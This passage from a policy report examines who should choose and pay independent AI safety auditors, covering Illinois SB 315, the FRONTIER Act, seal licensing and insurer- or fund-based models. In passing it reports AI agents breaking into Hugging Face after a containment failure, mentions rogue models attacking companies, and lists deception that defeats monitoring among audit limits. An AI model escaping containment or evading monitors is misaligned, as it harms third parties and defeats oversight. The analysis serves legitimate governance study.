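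|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the law's duties | Yes | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Compliance with the developer's framework | Yes | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the government |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | Not in the bill; rules to follow | Government and developer together, then a redacted copy for the public |
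| Connecticut pilot | Whether a model meets the IVO's approved standards | No | The IVO shares data and an annual report with the state; public disclosure undefined |

### The White House deadline and the EU's rules

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). That is well before Illinois requires it. The agreement is part of an accord with the Trump administration. The accord is "nonbinding", according to Semafor, as quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

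A hiring deadline doesn't determine what the auditors may charge for or whether the public will see their reports. A company that announces its auditor in December will have shown only that it has hired one, since the companies set January dates for standards on internal controls and may not yet have decided what the auditors should check.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The act doesn't require outside evaluators, but a voluntary code of practice does, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

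Manufacturers put the CE mark on products to declare that they meet EU rules. It will apply to "high-risk" AI systems such as hiring tools, not to general-purpose models themselves. Providers pay no fee to display the mark, and for most high-risk uses they assess their own systems, so the mark often doesn't mean that an outsider tested the system. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

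### Could an auditor sell the developer a badge?

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $500,000 for its Illinois audit, whatever the result. The auditor finds that the developer has substantially complied. A month later, it offers the developer a licence to use an "audited" seal in advertisements for $200,000 a year. It wouldn't sell the seal to a developer that failed, so it can earn $200,000 a year more from a pass than from a failure.

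The wording of SB 315's fee ban leaves it unclear whether a developer may buy a seal after passing its audit. The ban covers "any payment", not just the audit fee, and the developer could not have bought the seal without passing. But that phrase appears in a sentence about paying the auditor "for its services", and a developer that buys a seal after the report is finished may not have made any payment conditional on the result. No Illinois audit is due before 2028, so no court has had to decide. The terms of the sale would probably matter a good deal.

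| Terms of the sale | Does the fee ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| The audit contract sets a price for the seal if the developer passes | Very probably, because the parties agreed on a payment that depends on the result |
| The auditor has a public price list for seals, which only successful clients can buy | Arguably, because both sides know before the audit that a pass could bring a sale |
| The auditor first mentions the seal after delivering the report | Doubtful, because the developer attached no condition to the result |
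| Every audited developer can buy the seal, whatever the auditor found | Probably not, because the payment doesn't depend on the result |

The last arrangement would be lawful but could mislead people in another way, because an "audited" seal doesn't show whether the developer passed.

The ban on financial interests might cover what the fee ban misses, depending on what "financial interest" means. The Illinois General Assembly can't have meant it to include every payment from a client, because the next sentence of the text allows auditors to be paid. In financial auditing, the term usually means owning a company's shares or debt, and a licence is neither.

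The argument against the sale is stronger in the second year. The developer has to hire an auditor again, and if it keeps the same one, that auditor stands to lose $200,000 a year by failing the developer. The law bars a developer from hiring an auditor with a financial interest in it, so an interest created by last year's sale could disqualify the auditor this year. Timing also matters under New York City's rules on hiring tools, which exclude an auditor with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor "at any point during the bias audit". That wouldn't cover an interest that began after the audit.

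Readers of the audit report might not learn about the licence sale. The report has to describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and disclose any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit. But licence income belongs to the firm, and the law doesn't clearly require the report to mention it.

If the sale did break the law, only the state attorney general could act, and only against the developer. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 315 has no penalty for auditors.

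The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits would raise the same doubts because the bill uses the same words. The Under Secretary could ban display fees for the bill's IVOs or only require them to report the income. Connecticut's law doesn't prevent an IVO from charging for its seal, but the state could forbid this in its agreement with each IVO. The state could also suspend an IVO whose verification process was misleading.

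The duty to publish should limit the harm the sale could do in Illinois. Everyone will be able to read the reports for free, including those on developers that failed, so the licence buys only the use of a logo. But the auditor would still stand to make $200,000 a year from a pass.

### What the law on misleading claims adds

SB 315 also regulates what developers may claim, whether or not they paid for a seal. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could advertise that it was "independently audited for compliance with Illinois law" if that was true, but "independently proven safe" would be risky because the auditor checked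 compliance and may never have tested the model.

The FRONTIER Act's equivalent is much narrower. It would prohibit only knowingly false statements in the report a developer publishes with a new model, so it wouldn't cover advertisements. The bill would also block state rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, so it could replace Illinois's broader rule. General consumer-protection law would still apply, because the bill leaves alone state laws that don't single out AI developers.

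That law can apply to auditors as well as developers. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, of failing to do more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An AI auditor that sold a seal without doing the checks it had promised would risk a similar accusation.

Regulators have also acted against companies' own claims about AI. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such figure in its marketing. That December, the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition software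 was free of racial and gender bias.

These cases concerned claims that regulators considered false or unsupported. But in the seal example, the auditor did the work and the developer passed, so a regulator would have to argue that the advertisement left out an important fact, namely that the auditor earns more from clients that pass. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, whether this omission matters would depend partly on what readers expect. Most business customers know that companies pay their auditors, but they may not know that an auditor also sells the seal.

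State law may give customers a way to sue even though SB 315 doesn't. For example, a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explains that individuals in the state can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices and that courts can award punitive damages. But customers can sue only once they discover the deception, which may take years. TRUSTe missed checks as early as 2006, eight years before the FTC's case.

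## Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

Politicians, researchers and AI companies increasingly agree that someone other than the developer should test an AI model before its release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They disagree about who should hire the tester. Some proposals leave the choice to the developer, while others give it to an insurer or a common fund. Another would let developers keep paying the tester, but under much stricter rules on independence.

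To compare ways of choosing and paying evaluators, suppose a developer has promised not to release a model that gives usable answers to more than 20 of 2,000 requests for help with biological weapons. A week before the planned release, an outside evaluator counts 24 usable answers. Several are borderline, so an evaluator that wanted more work from the developer could decide that four were too vague to use and report a pass.

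Even if the evaluator is strict, the developer can keep trying for a pass. It could retrain the model, which would take time but might make it safer, or repeat the test on the same model with new requests. If the true rate is 24 in 2,000, each repeat has about a one in four chance of passing by luck, so three repeats would more likely than not include a pass. The developer could then advertise that result without disclosing the others.

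### Letting developers choose among licensed verifiers

Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces the idea behind the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Under their proposal, the government would set safety goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of meeting those goals.

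*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes how the idea of developers buying their own oversight has developed. Hadfield would require developers to buy it from a licensed regulator. Dean Ball argues for a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom has turned that version into model legislation. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it".

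Supporters argue that specialists can change a test as soon as a new danger appears, while a legislature may take years to change a law. King expects former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up IVOs. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). OpenAI's support improves the bill's chances but doesn't show how strict the IVOs would be.

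The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep an IVO honest. Suppose an IVO has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. If it fails a client's model, it might lose $2 million a year, whereas passing the model dishonestly risks all $10 million. Being honest is therefore more profitable if the IVO thinks it has more than a one in five chance of losing its licence over a dishonest pass.

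Weil doubts that the government could catch enough dishonest passes. Officials would have to second-guess the IVO's technical judgements and resist pressure from powerful companies. If the government had people who could do that, it would have much less need for IVOs. Weil expects that without such people, developers would shop for a lenient IVO, as bond issuers shopped for a lenient rating agency.

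But inspecting an IVO takes fewer people than doing all its work. The Gujarat reform re-checked only a fifth of the pollution readings, and a small government team could repeat a sample of each IVO's tests. Fathom also proposes that the government revoke an IVO's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Failure in the field is easier to judge, but with a biological weapon, the government could be waiting until people had died.

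King also counts on reputation, because no developer wants to hire an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer whose model has narrowly failed may prefer an incompetent IVO to a strict one.

In a voluntary scheme, that developer could withdraw and release the model without a seal. Under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers couldn't withdraw, but the next IVO report might not be due for six months, by which time the model could be on sale. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and exceeding the limit by four usable answers probably wouldn't qualify. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have ways of making developers close such gaps earlier.

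Legal protection for verified companies creates another problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Weil objects that a liability shield rewards a developer only for doing what earns the shield. In the example, the developer would have a strong reason to reduce the number of usable answers from 24 to 20, but much less reason to reduce it from 20 to 10.

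### Making insurers answer for the assessment

Weil would require developers to buy insurance covering harm to other people. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Each insurer would then examine the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and set a premium and safety conditions. The insurer would profit from an accurate assessment because it would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. The government wouldn't need to judge whether any model was safe.

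People who defend IVOs usually cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests and certifies products. Manufacturers pay UL for its tests, yet the public trusts its mark. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who had to pay when buildings burned, and that it earned its authority while it was accountable to those insurers.

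Weil argues that manufacturers' payments for safety tests do little harm today because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. Someone buying a heater, for example, wants it tested strictly. A company that buys access to an AI model has less reason to want strict tests, since a rogue model might attack a different company.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is closer to what Weil wants. Nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, so insurers pay when a client's car hits a pedestrian. Insurers jointly fund the IIHS, which publishes ratings of how well cars prevent such crashes. This supports Weil's argument about incentives, but an insurer's private assessment of one developer would be neither jointly funded nor published.

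AIUC already combines insurance with certification, but Weil would make cover compulsory. A developer has little reason to insure against damages so large that it could never pay them. If cover were compulsory, an insurer would pay at least part of those claims.

Critics doubt that anyone can price harms with so little history. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and that pools of insurers covered nuclear reactors after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 although none had melted down. An insurer unsure about a model would charge more, giving the developer a reason to be open about it.

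Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the risk of extreme catastrophes. As with AIUC's policies, an insurer's loss stops at the policy's limit, and an insurer that promised to cover a $1 trillion disaster would probably go bankrupt before paying in full. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private insurer could have covered.

The biological weapons test shows how serious this limit is. Suppose the model's extra usable answers raise the yearly chance of a successful attack from 10 in a million to 12 in a million. With a $1 billion policy, the insurer's expected loss rises from $10,000 to $12,000 a year, which is too little to justify delaying a release. Now suppose the model had narrowly failed a fraud test instead, raising the yearly chance of a $20 million claim from 10 to 12 per cent. The expected loss would rise by $400,000 a year, and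 the insurer might well insist on a repair.

Weil answers that many of the same precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses, such as securing the model against theft, containing it during tests and closely monitoring AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after the kind of containment failure that could also lead to something much worse. But an insurer worried about fraud and hacking would have little financial reason to pay for a biological weapons test.

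For the remaining danger, Weil proposes other measures:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, while the government kept watch over the risks that premiums leave out.
- Every frontier developer could have to pay a share of the damage when one of them caused a catastrophe, as American reactor operators do after a nuclear accident.
- The government could share the cost of extreme losses with insurers, as it does for terrorism.
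- Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

### Paying assessors from a common fund

A fund could take the choice of evaluator away from the developer without requiring the evaluator to be an insurer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate the contribution at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Contributions would grow as companies invested more.

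The fund would then select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from the industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie also propose several protections against conflicts of interest:

- Assessors would need a record of finding weaknesses in AI systems, as well as good security of their own.
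- They would move to a different company after a set period.
- They would have a protected way to report attempts to interfere with their work.
- Companies that retaliated against them would face sanctions.

This proposal is closest to the Gujarat reform, which combined central payment with random assignment and re-checks. An assessor who counted 24 usable answers would have no reason to fear losing the developer's business, because the developer couldn't hire or dismiss assessors.

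A $10 million contribution would probably be enough to pay for the audits. In a paper on AI audits, Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, while a shorter, less thorough one might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The contribution would pay for 16 of the shorter audits at $600,000 each.

But the companies could still influence the fund if they were free to stop contributing. If five developers each paid $30 million, the fund would lose a fifth of its income if one left. An administrator who wanted to keep all five might avoid assigning an assessor known to be strict. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them neutrally, but its industry fees would also be opt-in. Under a compulsory levy, developers could not threaten to withdraw their funding.

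Government involvement could bring political pressure instead. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. But a federal clearinghouse might face the same pressure, especially when assigning an auditor to a company with allies in the White House.

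A fund also gives assessors no direct stake in being right, so the administrator would have to re-check some assessments and stop hiring assessors who did poor work. A fund alone would not give assessors access to unreleased models either.

### Letting developers pay under stricter rules

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits that could start before anyone sets up a fund or an insurance market. The paper's many co-authors include Weil, Ball, and staff of Fathom and AIUC, though being an author didn't mean endorsing every claim. The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the developer is. A very thorough audit could therefore conclude with high confidence that the developer's safeguards were poor.

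| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor could still miss | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Intentional concealment, because the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, or faults in areas the auditor didn't sample | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, income from several clients, published contract terms |
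| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that also defeats the monitoring systems | Someone other than the developer must pay |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described only the first as immediately achievable. It projected that the second would become practical by mid-2026, but that the third and fourth would need heavy investment and might not be ready until 2027, if then.

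Payment could not depend on the audit's findings at any level. The lead auditor could not directly own shares in the developer, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Auditors would keep audits strictly separate from consulting. A public register would list auditors' financial ties, and standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop for favourable terms.

An auditor should avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other professions often limit each client's share to 10 or 15 per cent, but Brundage and colleagues warn that this may be too low for frontier AI because there are so few developers. With a 10 per cent limit, an auditor would need at least ten clients. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers would get an average of 20 per cent from each, so it would need other work or a higher limit.

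Even under these rules, an auditor may hope to work for the developer again. The paper acknowledges that letting companies choose their auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. It calls for research into other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, levies and funds run by regulators, with progress by the end of 2026. It doesn't recommend any of them yet because there is too little evidence about which works best.

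The paper's main safeguard in the meantime is a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The United States set up such a board for financial auditors, the PCAOB, after the Enron accounting scandal. Financial auditors have continued to struggle with conflicts of interest, so inspection helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Even people who campaign for independent audits can have ties to the industry. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage said those employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That motive is plausible, but METR refuses donations from employees of the leading companies.

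In the biological weapons example, the level of the audit would matter as much as the payment rules. If the developer had run the first test itself and got 24 usable answers, a first-level auditor might see only a later passing result. A second-level auditor would examine test records and repeat some of the developer's tests, so it should more easily discover that the developer had picked its best result.

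### When should a government body do the work?

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's business, but it may lack staff or expertise. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes to see when governments do the audits themselves. Eight were American, covering fields such as aviation, medical software and company accounts, and one was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

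Government bodies generally did more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checks were expensive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, government bodies help develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, where there are many products and less potential for harm, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government oversees them.

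Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI evaluation between government bodies and private auditors. Government bodies should be directly involved in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or could reveal dangerous information. Private auditors could check a developer's management, most of its security and its results on standard tests. An auditor appointed by the government would have to satisfy the government, not the developer, to be chosen again.

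Under this division, the government would probably be responsible for the biological weapons test, which would require many staff. Stein and colleagues scaled other regulators' staff numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. They got 100 to 200 people based on medical device regulation and 600 to 900 based on aviation regulation, but stress that these are rough estimates.

The comparison shows what governments do but doesn't measure how well it works. Aviation has a strong safety record, but Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A government evaluator also needs a legal right to see the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right, so Anthropic was able to decline the institute's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

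### What happens to the 24 answers?

The table shows what happens to the failed test under each of the four proposals. The third column leaves out victims of an attack, who could lose far more than anyone else.

| Who chooses the evaluator | Who learns of the failure | Who loses money if it stays hidden | Can the developer go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer and the IVO, and under the FRONTIER Act also the government if the failure is in the finished report | The IVO, if the government finds out and revokes its licence | Yes, to another IVO, or to none if the scheme is voluntary |
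| An insurer | The insurer and any evaluator it hires | The insurer, if the model causes harm that the policy covers | Yes, but the next insurer would take on the same risk |
| A common fund | The assessor, the developer and probably the fund | Nobody directly, though the assessor could lose later assignments | Not to another assessor, but it could leave a voluntary fund |
| The developer, under strict rules | The auditor, the developer's board and executives, and possibly a regulator | The auditor, if it loses its accreditation | Yes, for a later audit |

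An evaluator that doesn't need the developer's business is more likely to count all 24 answers. But changing who pays the evaluator doesn't oblige anybody to publish the results. The developer could still launch the model with a list of the tests it had passed, and customers couldn't tell that one was missing. An insurer that had paid for an expensive test might also prefer to keep the result private, so that its rivals couldn't use it to offer the developer a cheaper policy.

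The proposals differ in how much they would make public. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a redacted copy of each IVO report. Weil says an insurer's duty to disclose its assessments is like filing rates with a state regulator, where few customers would look for them. Brundage and colleagues want a public summary of each audit and suggest that, if the developer writes it, the auditor confirm that it is fair. Koivula and Tlaie want transparency standards but don't specify who would have to publish the results.

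A rule that covers only final reports could still miss the failure. Brundage and colleagues would let a developer fix problems before publication, which helps safety by rewarding quick repairs. If the developer retrained the model and it then gave only ten usable answers, customers would get a safer product. But customers who saw only the final pass couldn't distinguish this developer from one that had repeated the test until it got lucky. They would also need to know how many times the developer had run the test and what it had changed between runs.

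Publishing the results can't correct a lenient count either. If the developer had chosen an evaluator that dismissed four borderline answers to keep the developer's business, customers would read that the model had given 20 usable answers, even if the law required publication of the full result.
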